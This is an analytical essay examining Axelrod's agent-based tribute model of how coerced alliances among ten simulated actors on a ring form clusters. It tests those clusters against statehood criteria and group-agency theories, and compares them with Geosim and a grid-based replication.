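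Axelrod doesn't explain why there are usually two clusters, but one possible reason is that every war in the model has two sides. A third group can stay neutral as long as its members are equally committed to the demander and the target. But a single tribute payment to either one can bring a member into that actor's next war, which then increases its commitment to everyone on that side. Something like this probably happened to actor 4, which sat out the wars over 7 until year 41 and was a full participant five years later.

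Axelrod notes that in many cases one or two actors belonged to both of the large clusters. The definition permits this, since it requires only that each cluster's members be committed to one another. Such an actor can remain in both clusters because it stays neutral when it is equally committed to the demander and the target, and a war doesn't change the commitments of those who stay out of it. The sorting into clusters also doesn't always happen early. In population 1, the wars that ruined the strongest actor around year 911 were still drawing actors into two camps. Axelrod calls the two-cluster pattern common but doesn't say how many of his runs ended in it, and population 2 is the only one whose commitments he prints in full.

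### Which parts of the model does this need?

Axelrod also changed the rules in several other sets of runs, three of which help separate the growth of commitment from the rest of the model. He describes each in a sentence or two, without figures. He usually ran 50 populations at a time, according to a comment in the program on the Complexity of Cooperation Web Site, but he doesn't state in the paper how many he used for each result.

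In one variant, actors made demands without considering anyone's wealth or strength, and every target fought. Two clear clusters still formed, one with virtually all the wealth. So the sorting doesn't depend on actors seeking out weak or lucrative targets, or on targets weighing the cost of a war. Repeated fights in which third parties join the side they are more committed to are enough to sustain it.

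But they aren't enough to start it. If everyone always fights, nobody pays the tribute that creates the first commitment, so a population that began with none would remain ten separate actors. Axelrod must have given the actors some commitments at the start, although he doesn't mention it.

According to the program's version history, version 3.8 added the rule for choosing targets at random, which Axelrod labelled as a check on a "loyalty only variant". It also added an option to start the actors with random commitments, which draws each actor's commitment to every other separately, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. If Axelrod used this option in the loyalty-only variant, the variant shows wars sorting actors who already have commitments to one another into two camps. That would be a strong result about how clusters sharpen, but it would not explain how they begin.

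In another variant, two neighbours (actors 4 and 5 in the program) started 10% committed to each other, and every other pair started at zero. Axelrod reports that the two became completely committed to each other and that both tended to prosper.

The rules help to explain why a small initial commitment between actors 4 and 5 has such a large effect. Unlike in a standard run, even the first war can create commitment. If 5 attacks 6, actor 4 joins 5, and their commitment rises to 20%. If 5 has 400 units and 6 has 420, actor 5 would make no demand alone, but 10% of 4's 400 units brings its side to 440, so it can. Actor 5 can also make demands of 3, on the far side of 4, from the beginning, while other actors can't reach past their neighbors until somebody pays tribute. At first, a single fight between 4 and 5 would erase this advantage. Axelrod doesn't say how often that happened.

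The remaining experiment applied different commitment rules to one actor. When the other nine could form commitments with one another but not with that actor, it did very poorly. When they could form commitments only with that actor, it did very well.

These results, which measure wealth, show how much an actor benefits from commitments. The excluded actor can make demands only on its two neighbours and has to face every demand alone, even when a whole cluster supports the actor making it. In the opposite case, the favoured actor could in time have nine supporters, while each of the others could have only the favoured actor. It could build a path around the ring, and no other actor could form a rival alliance to stop it.

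An actor with no commitments never loses anything in other actors' wars. The excluded actor still did very poorly, which suggests that facing every threat alone does more damage than fighting for allies would.

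## What happens after the clusters have formed?

Tribute continued inside the clusters, since commitment doesn't stop two actors from extorting each other. According to Axelrod, the strongest member of a cluster typically stayed strong by collecting from the others. He compares many clusters to empires, with one powerful actor and several weak ones that pay it.

### How does a leader collect tribute?

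The members of a cluster defend one another against outsiders, but they may not help one another against their own strongest member, the leader. Suppose all members are 100% committed to one another. If the leader makes a demand of one member, the rest are equally committed to both and stay neutral. The target then faces the leader alone, and if the leader has 10,000 units, paying is cheaper than fighting for any target.

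The demander's rule multiplies the target's vulnerability by its possible payment. For a leader with 10,000 units and a target that nobody helps, this gives:

| Target's wealth | Vulnerability | Possible payment | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 100 | 99 |
| 250 | 0.975 | 250 | 244 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 250 | 225 |
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 250 | 125 |

The most attractive target has 250 units. Paying leaves it with nothing, and it needs 13 harvests to build up 250 again. The leader gets a turn about once every three years, so by its next turn another member is usually the better target. Axelrod observes that a leader's demands therefore tend to rotate among the members, which keeps any of them from growing very strong. This happens because the leader goes wherever the most money is, not because the model has a rule for keeping followers weak.

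The contiguity rule can interfere with this rotation, although Axelrod doesn't mention it. To reach a member two places away, the leader needs the actor between them to take its side, which that actor won't do if it is equally committed to both. In Axelrod's published commitments for population 2 at year 50, actor 6 was 100% committed to both 5 and 7, so actor 7 could make a demand of 6 but not of 5. Rotation through a whole cluster works only while its members are more committed to the leader than to one another. Years of paying tribute to the leader would tend to produce that pattern, but wars against outsiders eventually raise every commitment in the cluster to 100%.

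### How did a second member grow rich?

In population 3, actor 7 led a cluster of actors 4 to 8. After about year 100, actor 5 also grew rich. Axelrod attributes such cases mainly to luck. A weak member occasionally escapes demands long enough to make demands of still weaker members. If it then happens to get several turns close together, it can collect enough that the leader no longer gains by challenging it.

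Wealth gives a member some protection, as the table above shows, because tribute is capped at 250 however rich the target is, while the target's vulnerability falls as its wealth approaches the leader's. A leader with 10,000 units would rather demand tribute from a member with 130 than from one with 5,000. But moderate wealth gives little protection. A member with 1,000 units is still a better target than any member with less than about 230, so if the leader has recently taken the others' wealth, it will demand tribute from the richer member again.

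There is also a limit to what one leader can take. A leader averages 0.3 turns a year and collects at most 250 per turn, or 75 a year. The other four members of a five-member cluster together receive 80 a year from the harvest. So even a leader that collected the full 250 every turn would leave some wealth that another member could gather.

Actor 5 may also have benefited from its position, since actor 6 stood between it and the leader. If 6 was equally committed to both, 7 couldn't have made a demand of 5. Axelrod doesn't print the commitments for population 3, so this is only a guess.

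### When do members of a cluster fight one another?

Members of the same cluster sometimes fight each other. Axelrod calls these fights civil wars. A leader that took sides could usually prevent them. If it sided with the target, the target would normally be too well defended for anyone to demand tribute, and if it sided with the demander, the target would normally pay.

But a leader that is equally committed to the demander and the target stays neutral. This is most likely once both commitments have reached 100%, because neither can rise further. So the leader becomes less able to keep the peace between two members as it becomes fully committed to each.

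Population 2 at year 50 shows who would have fought whom. If actor 5 had made a demand of actor 6 and 6 had refused, actor 7 would have stayed out, since it was 100% committed to both. Actor 4 was 100% committed to 5 but only 60% to 6, so it would have joined 5. Each such war would have lowered the commitment between 4 and 6 by 10 points, and the second would have brought it to 40%, below the level that defines a cluster. (As far as the record shows, they had no such falling-out. Population 2 had no wars of any kind after year 200.)

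Civil wars happen only among the poorer members, because a target with 1,000 units or more always pays tribute. Axelrod doesn't report how common they were.

### How did the strongest actor in population 1 collapse?

For most of its history, population 1 had three wealthy actors, 2, 4 and 5, and actor 5 became the richest. Then all three suddenly declined, which Axelrod traces to a series of wars that began in year 911.

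In that year, actor 10 made a demand of its neighbour, actor 9, and 9 refused. Actors 5, 6, 7 and 8 joined 9, while 1, 2, 3 and 4 joined 10, so all ten actors were at war. Actor 5 sided with actor 9 because it was 10% committed to actor 9 and had no commitment to actor 10. It put a tenth of its wealth into the war and lost only a little.

The war also raised actor 5's commitment to every actor on its side by 10 points. Later the same year, actor 9 attacked actor 10, with the same actors on each side. This time actor 5 contributed 20% of its wealth and lost more. The same two groups fought five more wars between 915 and 918. Each war raised the commitments within both groups, so the members put more of their wealth into the next one and did more damage to the other side.

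The rules allow a rough estimate of what this cost. As a share of its wealth, an ally loses

0.25 × its commitment × (strength of the other side / strength of its own side)

If the two sides were about equal, actor 5 would have lost 2.5% of its wealth in the first war and 5% in the second. If its contribution then rose by 10 percentage points each time, it would have put 70% of its wealth into the seventh war and lost 17.5%. Over the seven wars, it would have lost a little more than half of what it had in 911. If it made any of the demands itself, it would have lost more, since a demander commits all its wealth to the fight.

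Axelrod reports that the fighting destroyed over three-fourths of the population's wealth. Each war destroys a quarter of the strength the two sides put into it, so a loss that large would have taken at least five wars, even if every actor had contributed everything to each one. If commitments had all started as low as actor 5's, even seven wars wouldn't have been enough. So either other rich actors were already much more committed to their side, or later wars added to the losses. Axelrod's chart of the collapse runs to year 950, and fights were frequent for the rest of the run.

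The poorer actors almost certainly provoked these wars by refusing to pay. The two groups met at two places on the ring, between 9 and 10 and between 4 and 5. The contiguity rule let a demander from one group reach only the actors at the edge of the other. Actors 4 and 5 were rich enough that they would have paid 250 rather than fight. So the actor that refused in each of the seven wars was probably 9 or 10, and the richest actors had no say in the decision.

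### Why would a weak actor start a war that ruins its patron?

In the model, a strong actor can be weakened by the fights of weaker actors it is committed to. Axelrod calls this "imperial overstretch", the historian Paul Kennedy's term for the danger of taking on too many commitments.

Suppose a weak actor, the client, has 500 units. Its patron has 10,000 and is 50% committed to it. An attacking side with a strength of 6,000 demands the usual 250 from the client.

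- The defending strength is 500 + 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,500.
- The attackers do 0.25 × 6,000 = 1,500 units of damage.
- The client bears 500/5,500 of this, or about 136.
- The patron bears 5,000/5,500 of it, or about 1,364.

The client would lose 250 units by paying and 136 by fighting, so it fights. This saves the client 114 units, but its patron loses 1,364 and the attackers lose 1,375. The war destroys 2,875 units in total, whereas paying the 250 would have destroyed none.

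The patron would be more than 1,100 units better off if it could pay the 250 for its client. But an ally in the model can't pay for another actor, advise it to give in, or refuse to join. The client counts only its own losses, and the demander doesn't consider its allies' losses either.

This attack leads to war only if the patron's commitment is between 30% and 50%. The client would pay if it were 20% or less, and the attackers would make no demand if it were 60% or more.

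A patron could avoid overstretch by committing itself fully against an attacker whose strength stayed at 6,000. In population 1, however, each war raised commitments on both sides, so the attack grew along with the defence. Greater commitment mainly meant that each war destroyed more.

The losses also don't discourage the patron from joining the next war. Fighting beside a client increases the patron's commitment to that client even if the war was a disaster, and only fighting against the client can reduce it. A patron in the model can't respond to a ruinous war by leaving the alliance, as a government might, so its collapse in these runs depends partly on its inability to learn from its losses.

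### How different were the five histories?

The collapse was unusual. It happened in only one of the five populations, although all five used the same rules and differed only in the initial wealths and the order in which actors got their turns. Axelrod describes three of them in some detail:

| Population | Wealthy actors | Wars | Total wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Many at first, then fewer, with a resurgence in the last 100 years | Collapses after about year 900 |
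| 2 | 4 | None after year 200 | Grows steadily |
| 3 | 2 | An uneven pattern throughout | Several moderate declines |

About the fourth and fifth he says only that they showed still other combinations.

Axelrod doesn't explain why population 2 stayed peaceful for 800 years. One possible reason is that the actors at the edges of its two clusters grew rich. Any demand from one cluster to the other has to target one of these actors, and a target with at least 1,000 units pays. Disputes between the clusters would then end in tribute instead of war, and each payment would slightly increase the commitment between the payer and the receiver.

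Five runs are too few to show how often collapses should happen. Ortiz (2008) reimplemented the model and ran it 100 times with Axelrod's settings for *Formación de Estructuras en un Modelo Sociodinámico de Conflictos*, an undergraduate physics thesis at the Universidad de Los Andes in Venezuela. He found that total wealth tended to grow despite collapses, that a few actors held most of it, and that a major collapse occurred in very few runs, though he doesn't say how many. His descriptions of individual runs also follow Axelrod's text very closely, so the thesis is weaker confirmation than 100 runs might suggest.

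Large wars still recurred in runs of up to 10,000 years, and strong actors continued to rise and fall. Axelrod made these runs to test whether 1,000 years was too short for every population to become peaceful. He gives no figures for them and doesn't say how many he made.

Long peace doesn't protect a population, and one reason may be that, under the model's rules, the damage from a war grows with the actors' wealth, which builds up during peace. The harvest adds only 200 units a year in total, no matter how rich the actors are. If ten actors with 20,000 units between them fight a war at full commitment, they lose 5,000, or 25 years of harvests. If they have 180,000, they lose 45,000, or 225 years of harvests.

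### Did the actors that started rich end up rich?

An actor's starting wealth did not noticeably affect its chance of success, which Axelrod defined as having more than 10,000 units after 1,000 years. Of the 50 actors in the five populations, 14 succeeded. Seven of them had started with less than the average wealth and seven with more.

Axelrod found this surprising because a richer actor should be better able to make early demands and build a dominant position. But early wealth also makes an actor an attractive target, and it can lead the actor to make demands that its neighbours refuse.

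Axelrod concludes that initial wealth doesn't predict success, which is a little too strong for 14 cases. If, over many runs, two thirds of successful actors came from the richer half, a sample of 14 would still include seven or more from the poorer half about 15% of the time. The test also covers only small differences. Initial wealth ranged from 300 to 500, so the largest possible lead equalled only ten harvests. The runs don't show what would happen to an actor that started with ten times as much as its neighbours.

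### Would they have done better alone?

Most of the actors would have ended with more wealth in isolation. An isolated actor that started with 400 units would have ended with 20,400, more than twice Axelrod's threshold for success of 10,000. The 36 actors that ended with 10,000 or less therefore had less than half of what they would have had in isolation, and some of the 14 successful actors may also have fallen short of 20,400.

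Axelrod doesn't make this comparison in the paper, but he clearly had it in mind when he wrote the program. In a mode that tests new decision rules against old ones, the code on the Complexity of Cooperation Web Site calculates how many actors did better than they would have alone.

Under the model's rules, the average actor can't gain from the tribute system, however well the clusters protect their members. Tribute only moves wealth from one actor to another, and wars destroy it. The harvest is the same whether or not the actors interact, so ten actors who left one another alone would end with about 204,000 units in total, and any war would lower that figure.

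The collapse in population 1 shows how large the loss could be. Even if its actors had never fought before year 911, they would have had only about 186,000 units in total that year. Losing over three-fourths of this would have left them with less than 47,000, or under 5,000 each. By then, an isolated actor would have had more than 18,000.

A few actors did gain, most clearly in population 2. It had no wars after year 200, so it kept all 160,000 units harvested over the last 800 years. If only its four successful actors passed 10,000, the other six held at most 60,000 of this. The four would then have averaged at least 25,000, so at least one ended well above the 20,400 it could have expected alone.

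## Do the clusters count as new actors?

Axelrod judged whether a cluster counts as a political actor by asking whether it behaves like a state. He drew up three criteria, largely from international law and practice on the recognition of new states, and used the United States to illustrate them. A cluster can qualify even though the tribute system leaves most actors poorer than they would have been on their own, since many real states have impoverished the people they ruled.

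| Criterion | The United States | Axelrod's verdict on the clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Control over subordinates: little rebellion | Little rebellion, at least until the Civil War | No member fought the strongest member of its cluster |
| 1. Control over subordinates: no independent foreign policy | The separate states may not make treaties with other nations | Rare exceptions, when a client dragged the strongest member into trouble |
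| 2. Collective action: the strong protect the weak | Federal interests prevail over state interests in some important matters | Met |
| 2. Collective action: a joint foreign policy | A common policy on war and peace | Met, in both attack and defence |
| 3. Recognition by others | France and Britain recognised its independence | Met, because outsiders foresaw the members' joint action and allowed for it |

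Axelrod concluded that the clusters showed all the attributes of a new political actor "to a high degree". He gives no counts for any of the criteria, so "little" and "rare" are his own judgements.

The American example also sets a higher standard than the list. Axelrod describes the second criterion for the thirteen colonies as collective control over some important resources, which they gained by setting up a central government. For the clusters, he asks only whether the strong protect the weak and whether the members act together, a test that a protection racket could pass without a central government.

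### Could the members have rebelled?

Axelrod says the model's assumptions don't rule out rebellion, because several members could have joined forces against the leader, the strongest member. No rule protects leaders, but the rules give rebels very little opportunity, and a successful revolt would usually not involve a fight.

A member could rebel either by demanding tribute from the leader or by refusing to pay it. Suppose the leader has 10,000 units, another member has 4,000, and all the members are equally committed to one another. If the poorer member considers making a demand of the leader, everyone else is as committed to one as to the other and stays neutral. The would-be rebel has only its own strength, so it calculates the leader's vulnerability as

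(4,000 − 10,000) / 4,000 = −1.5

An actor makes a demand only if this number is positive, so there is no demand here. The same is true of every other member, since all are poorer than the leader. The result holds as long as the commitments are equal, whether they are all 50% or all 100%.

Refusing to pay doesn't help either, because a member that faces a rich leader alone can't save anything by fighting.

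Wars against outsiders push clusters toward this kind of equality. In population 2 at year 50, only four of the 21 pairs within clusters still had commitments below 100%. A third member would have helped a rebel against the cluster's leader only if it was more committed to the rebel than to the leader, so its pairing with the leader had to be one of those four.

While commitments are still unequal, members of a cluster can combine against its leader. Suppose actor 7 is the leader, with 5,000 units, and actors 5 and 6 have 3,000 each. Actor 5 is fully committed to 6 but only 60% committed to 7. If 6 makes a demand of 7, actor 5 sides with 6, and the two have 6,000 units against the leader's 5,000, assuming nobody helps the leader.

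The leader would lose 1,500 by fighting, so it pays 250. Two members have extorted money from their own leader without a fight, and the payment even makes actors 6 and 7 more committed to each other.

Any leader with at least 1,000 units would do the same. So a count of fights would show no rebellion even if the members extorted money from such a leader every year. A leader that rich fights only when it makes the demand and a member with allies refuses.

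Axelrod's program on the Complexity of Cooperation Web Site has an option for reporting "potential rebellions", but it is turned off in the posted version. The option reports fights in which an actor attacks a richer one to which it is 100% committed. It would therefore miss a leader that paid, a member that refused the leader's demand, and attacks by a member whose commitment to the leader was between 50% and 90%. Axelrod doesn't say whether he used the option to reach his verdict.

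Even when members could combine, the other rules tend to discourage them:

- A member that has often paid tribute to the leader will tend to defend it against a fellow member.
- A potential rebel chooses the most attractive target, and that is rarely the leader. In the example above, the leader's product of vulnerability and possible payment is only 42. A member with 45 units and no allies would be a better target, and one with 250 would be more than five times as attractive.

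A member that had just paid everything it owned would have 60 units again after three harvests. So actor 6 will normally extort tribute from someone poorer whenever it can reach one.

Revolts were still possible in some cases. In population 2 at year 50, for example, actor 4 would have joined 5 against 6. If 6 was the richest of the three but had less than 4 and 5 combined, a demand by 5 on 6 would have been the kind of revolt Axelrod had in mind. Revolts could also have led to fights early in a run, when a leader might have had less than 1,000 units.

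As Axelrod says, the absence of rebellion therefore follows from the rules and is not assumed in them. But for a rich leader in a settled cluster, we can derive this result in a few lines, so seeing it in the runs adds little evidence.

This control is also limited. The leader is safe because the other members stay neutral and no rebel is strong enough alone. Real rulers benefit from this too, but they can also give orders. A cluster's leader can only take members' money, and it sometimes stands aside while other members fight civil wars.

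### Who decides a cluster's foreign policy?

Every member has the same chance of getting a turn, so the leader of a five-member cluster gets only a fifth of the cluster's turns. On the other turns, another member chooses whom to threaten, and it considers its allies' strength but doesn't need their permission. When an outsider demands tribute from a member, that member alone decides whether to pay or fight.

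Axelrod considers independent foreign policy rare because he counts only the cases in which a client dragged its leader into trouble. But clients always have this independence, since no leader can stop a client from provoking an outsider or order it to pay. The model also has no equivalent of the American ban on separate treaties. Its closest equivalent to a treaty is a tribute payment, which creates a commitment between two actors, and members are free to pay outsiders.

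A cluster still looks united from outside because its members are at least 50% committed to one another. If every member is less than 50% committed to every outsider, all the members that the contiguity rule allows to take part will join the same side.

A member in this position can't fight a war alone, because the others always join in. Whoever gets the turn chooses the target and the rest follow, but someone who saw only a list of the wars might conclude that the members had agreed on a policy.

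This makes joint action in war the best supported of Axelrod's verdicts. The program contains no rule about clusters, so the division into two blocs is a real result of the runs, even though joint action follows almost automatically once the blocs exist. But Axelrod counts joint action twice in the clusters' favor, once under joint foreign policy and again when he says members seldom had a foreign policy of their own.

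The protection of the weak comes more from the model's assumptions, because the commitment rules link tribute to protection from the start. The runs show who ends up protecting whom.

The protection can be very effective. A member with 100 units would otherwise be at risk from any richer neighbour, but if its leader has 10,000 units and is fully committed to it, an outsider needs more than 10,100 to make a demand. Nothing protects the member from the leader, though, which can collect the 100 units on its next turn. This is a narrow kind of paternalism, and it fits Tilly's comparison of rulers to racketeers quite well.

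Clusters also share something like the important resources in Axelrod's American example. At full commitment, the members in effect have a common army for the length of a war. But they have no common treasury, because any tribute goes to the actor that demanded it, and the rest get no share even if their strength made the threat possible.

### Do outsiders recognise a cluster?

Axelrod argues that outsiders recognize clusters as new actors. Before making a demand, they foresee that a cluster's members will act together and take this into account. Because clusters are stable, he says, this short-term calculation amounts to long-term recognition.

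Axelrod acknowledges that the first step follows from the assumption that everyone in the model knows everyone else's wealth and commitments. The program uses the same rule to work out who would fight on each side in year 1 and year 900, whether or not clusters exist.

In year 11 of population 1, for example, actor 3 took into account that actor 4 would support actor 5, with help probably worth about 2 units. If foreseeing an ally's help is enough for recognition, then actor 3 recognised 4 and 5 as a new political actor, which is implausible. So we can't use this calculation to distinguish a new state from a very weak alliance.

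The model's actors calculate only who would fight now, so they treat an alliance that will last one year the same as one that will last 500. A cluster's stability therefore doesn't amount to recognition by the other actors. When a real government recognises a new state, it can sign agreements with that state because it expects the state to be there to keep them.

Recognition also means dealing with the group as a single party. After France recognised the United States, it could make an agreement with one government that applied to all thirteen states. In the model, an outsider can deal only with a cluster's individual members. If it pays tribute to one member, that member or any other can still demand tribute from it later the same year.

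A harder test would be to hide the commitments, so that each actor had to guess them from past wars. If an actor that had repeatedly fought 5 and 6 together came to expect both whenever it threatened either, it would have learned to treat them as a unit. The model could then show this expectation forming, instead of giving actors the commitments directly.

### What would make a cluster an agent?

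Philosophers have asked a similar question about companies, churches and states. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that such organisations can be agents in their own right. As *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises their view, an agent needs beliefs about the world, desires or preferences, and the capacity to process them.

According to List, in *Group agency and social ontology*, social scientists often have good reason to attribute beliefs and desires to groups, even though group agency has "individualistic" foundations. So we can't dismiss a cluster as an actor merely because all its behaviour comes from the rules its members follow.

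But acting together isn't enough to make a group an agent. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, gives the example of strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act jointly, but they have no organisation to determine what they would do if there were a life raft on the beach, or if the child were on a crumbling cliff. A group agent needs a way to make new plans so that it can pursue its goals in many different situations.

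A cluster is more durable than the group on the beach. Its members will defend one another against different attackers, year after year. But it is hard to name a goal the cluster pursues. Increasing the members' combined wealth is an obvious candidate, since they would all have more to put into one another's defence.

Clusters regularly act against that goal. In the overstretch example, the client refused to pay 250 units, which started a war that cost the client and its patron 1,500 units between them. A group trying to preserve its total wealth would have paid, but no other member could force the client to.

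The members of a stable coalition reliably take one another's side. A unified actor differs mainly because it also has a way of deciding what the whole group will do, even when a member would prefer something else. A national government, for instance, can make a border province accept a settlement it dislikes, but a cluster can't do that to its members.

Pettit describes two broad ways in which a group can reach a common decision. The simpler one, which he takes from Thomas Hobbes, is to follow a spokesperson who sets the group's aims and assigns the members tasks. He adds that such a group may really be just one individual who has gained power by getting others to carry out his or her wishes. Unlike such a spokesperson, the leader of a cluster can't set the other members' aims or assign them tasks.

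The other way is to build a procedure that combines the members' views. Simply counting votes can give inconsistent results. Suppose three rulers will attack a rival only if it is weak and its allies will stay away. The first and second rulers think the rival is weak. The second and third think its allies will stay away. A majority thinks each condition is met, but only the second ruler thinks both are, so a majority opposes the attack.

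This is a version of what Pettit calls the discursive dilemma. To act consistently, the group has to reject one of its majority votes, so it needs a procedure for choosing which one. In that sense, the group forms its own judgment. A cluster never faces this problem because its members don't decide anything together.

Coercion, on the other hand, need not disqualify the clusters. Pettit requires the members of a group agent to go along with it knowingly, but not necessarily willingly. His example is workers who take a job because they would otherwise starve.

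Defenders of the model could object that Pettit is writing about human beings, while Axelrod's actors are a few lines of code. Pettit says that a colony of ants or a hive of bees acts like a single agent, although its members behave more or less mechanically. Perhaps a cluster is more like a hive than a company.

I think this is the best philosophical case for the clusters, but the comparison is still too generous.

  

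Bees acting separately keep the hive going when its food sources, nesting sites or enemies change. A cluster lasts mainly because commitments never fade, and its members do nothing to preserve it when conditions change. They extort money from one another and draw one another into ruinous wars.

### What if conquered units lost their independence?

Axelrod deliberately kept his ten actors separate. The political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman, whom Axelrod thanks in his paper, instead built models in which states grow by conquest. Cederman (2002), in *Endogenizing geopolitical boundaries with agent-based modeling*, shared Axelrod's complaint that researchers too often treat actors as fixed.

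*Growing Sovereignty* (Cederman and Girardin, 2005) describes these models, known as Geosim. They begin with a grid of small territories, comparable to villages or counties. States expand by conquest, and each conquered territory becomes a province directly controlled by a capital. The larger state clearly acts as a single actor, because its provinces have lost their autonomy.

The drawback is that this unity comes from a rule, so Geosim can show how large states become and where their borders end up, but not how a capital gains control over its provinces. Cederman and Girardin acknowledge that the models "hard-wire direct rule". In Axelrod's model, by contrast, blocs form without any rule that creates them, but they never become unified.

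Cederman and Girardin also use a classification by the political scientist Robert Gilpin, who distinguishes changes in the kinds of actor that exist, changes in which particular actors exist and where their boundaries lie, and changes in how existing actors interact. Alliances belong to the last category. Axelrod wanted to produce new actors, but all ten of his original actors keep making their own decisions, so the clusters fit more naturally with alliances.

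### Aren't real empires just as loose?

One could reply that this is too much to ask, because Axelrod modelled empires, and historical empires were seldom tightly organised. Cederman and Girardin quote Tilly's later work on the large European states before the seventeenth century, which ruled through powerful intermediaries. These intermediaries had considerable autonomy, obstructed demands that didn't suit them, and made money from their positions. In return, they gave the ruler tribute and kept the population obedient.

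If a state needs direct control over all its parts, most large European states of the time would fail the test. Cederman and Girardin built another model to study how states moved to direct rule. In it, states can have several layers of authority, and a central ruler can bypass the intermediate layers and govern the territories below them directly. Technological change was enough to produce this shift in the model. Political unity can therefore come in degrees, and we shouldn't reject the clusters as actors just because they fall short of a modern state.

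Confederations are also loose, but a group with a weak centre can still have one body that represents it abroad. Under the Articles of Confederation, the American Congress couldn't tax the states and had to ask them for money, but it could make war and sign treaties on their behalf.

Clusters have no such body, and their commitments also differ from those of an empire. A lord who held land from a king owed him military service, but he usually couldn't call out the king's army for his own quarrels. In the model, a cluster's leader is richer than the other members but has no more authority. Commitments are always equal in both directions, so a poor member can draw on the leader's wealth on the same terms as the leader can draw on the member's.

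Compared with a loose empire instead of a modern state, the clusters do well on some of Axelrod's criteria and badly on others:

- **Joint action in war:** Clusters may do better than real empires here. A fully committed member never arrives late, sends fewer troops than it promised or bargains for better terms.
- **Protection of the weak:** They offer strong protection against outsiders and none against the leader, much as Tilly's racketeers do. The commitment rules supply most of this result.
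- **Little rebellion:** Rich leaders are very secure, but the count of fights would miss most successful revolts.
- **No independent foreign policy:** Clusters fail this one in substance, because any member can start a war for all the others.
- **Recognition by others:** The model hardly tests this, since outsiders calculate the strength of a cluster just as they would that of any temporary alliance.

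On this evidence, a cluster is a very reliable military alliance whose richest member extorts money from the rest. That is a substantial result given that the ten actors start with no ties, but a cluster is still only partly a new political actor.

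## How far do the results depend on the rules chosen?

Axelrod's evidence for new actors comes mainly from five runs of ten actors on a ring. He then changed the rules in several ways, but reports each result in a few sentences, with no counts or averages.

Five runs are too few to estimate precisely how often something happens. One of the five ended in a major collapse, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 72% for the true rate. No member fought its cluster's leader in any of the five populations, but even an event that occurs in 45% of all runs would be absent from all five about one time in twenty.

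Although Axelrod's Macintosh could have produced another 100 runs in under 40 minutes, his analysis was slow because he followed individual actors through particular wars, much as a historian would. This method is enough to show that coerced alliances can become new political actors, but it leaves open how easily a change in the rules would undo that result.

### What if demanders avoided targets that would fight?

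In the standard model, a demander picks the most attractive target without considering whether that target will pay. Axelrod also tried a more cautious rule, under which a demander ignores any target that would lose less by fighting than by paying. A single actor using the cautious rule did much better than the others. When all the other actors were cautious, a single actor using the standard rule did worse than the rest.

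If actors could copy whatever worked best, the cautious rule would probably spread, though Axelrod reports only these two extreme cases, so we don't know how it does in a mixed population. Its spread would change the model drastically. Every actor knows the others' wealth and commitments, so a cautious demander can always predict the reply and never makes a demand that leads to a war. If all ten actors are cautious, there are no wars.

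For the first 25 years, no actor would have the 1,000 units needed to make any other actor pay, so nothing would happen except the harvest. In the standard model, population 2 already had nine committed pairs by then.

After that, payments could begin and would gradually create commitments, but the wars that split population 2 into two blocs couldn't occur, and the population would keep everything it harvested. The actors might end up in one dense network of commitments, or tribute alone might still sort them into groups. Axelrod doesn't report which would happen.

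The two blocs may depend on a mistake that the actors could correct with one extra calculation, which would weaken the claim that extortion builds new actors. One could defend the standard rule as a crude substitute for the ignorance of real governments, which misjudge whether a threat will work because they can't see one another's commitments. That's a reasonable defence, but it fits badly with a model in which every actor has perfect information and fails to use it.

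### What if everyone could reach everyone?

Axelrod also dropped the contiguity rule, as if the actors had navies instead of armies. A single powerful actor then tended to dominate, and commitments became relatively dense. He guessed that a two-dimensional map would give results in between, since each actor would have more neighbours than on a ring but couldn't reach everyone.

The thesis by Minta Gómez comes closest to testing that guess. He put 100 actors on a 10-by-10 grid whose opposite edges join, so that each has four neighbours, and gave out 33 turns a year instead of three. The other numbers were Axelrod's. He ran this version 50 times for 1,000 years, and then did the same with a version in which every actor could reach every other. These are his averages for the last 500 years:

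| | Grid | Unlimited reach |
|---|---|---|
| Wars per year | 7.9 | 19.6 |
| Share of wars in which demander and target were at least 50% committed to each other | 86% | 90% |
| Gini index of wealth | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Total wealth of all 100 actors | 270,000 | 1,900 |

The Gini index measures inequality. It is the sum of the differences in wealth between all pairs of actors, counting each pair once, divided by the product of the number of actors and their total wealth. The result is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one actor has everything. If 14 of 100 actors shared all the wealth equally and the rest had nothing, the index would be 0.86. If 28 shared it equally, the index would be 0.72.

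Unlimited reach made wealth less concentrated than the grid did, the opposite of what Axelrod expected. No lasting leader emerged either. Minta Gómez compares the changing distribution of power to a turbulent fluid, and thinks the actors were too poor for any of them to build up a lead.

These 100 actors were extremely poor. Their combined wealth averaged less than the 2,000 units they harvested each year. Over the same period, 100 isolated actors would have averaged about 1.5 million units in total, and even the actors on the grid had less than a fifth of that.

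The number of actors probably explains much of the poverty. In a population of ten, an actor can be drawn into at most three wars a year. With 100 actors and 33 turns, it can be drawn into 33, while its own harvest is still 20 units. Contiguity limits this exposure on the grid, where most wars involved few actors, but not when every actor can join every war.

The demander's rule makes matters worse, because it leads poor demanders to choose targets with about half their own wealth, which refuse to pay. A demander with 99 possible targets can usually find one like this, whereas on a ring it has only two neighbours, and neither may fit. The resulting wars keep everyone below the 1,000 units at which demands start to succeed reliably. A population of ten has a better chance of escaping this poverty, and the first actor to escape could become the dominant one that Axelrod saw.

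These explanations follow from the rules, but nobody has isolated the cause. Minta Gómez changed the number of actors and the geography together, and he reports no runs with 100 actors on a ring or with ten actors and unlimited reach. His results therefore don't contradict Axelrod's, but they show that unlimited reach doesn't always lead to one actor dominating.

### Do clusters form on a map?

Blocs formed in the one population whose commitments Minta Gómez mapped for the grid. He drew the actors as a network, linking every two that were at least 50% committed to each other, and used a standard algorithm to find groups with many internal links. Groups were visible by year 50, and by year 100 there were two, with no links between them. This test is looser than Axelrod's, which requires every pair in a cluster to reach 50%, but the two-bloc pattern is recognisably the same.

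Geography still mattered on a grid, even though an actor there can often go around a neighbour that won't cooperate. Wars became about half as common with each extra step between the demander and the target.

Later, actors moved between coalitions, and the coalitions changed in size and power. This fits Axelrod's account less well. If members come and go, he can't rely on the stability of clusters to argue that outsiders recognise them as new actors.

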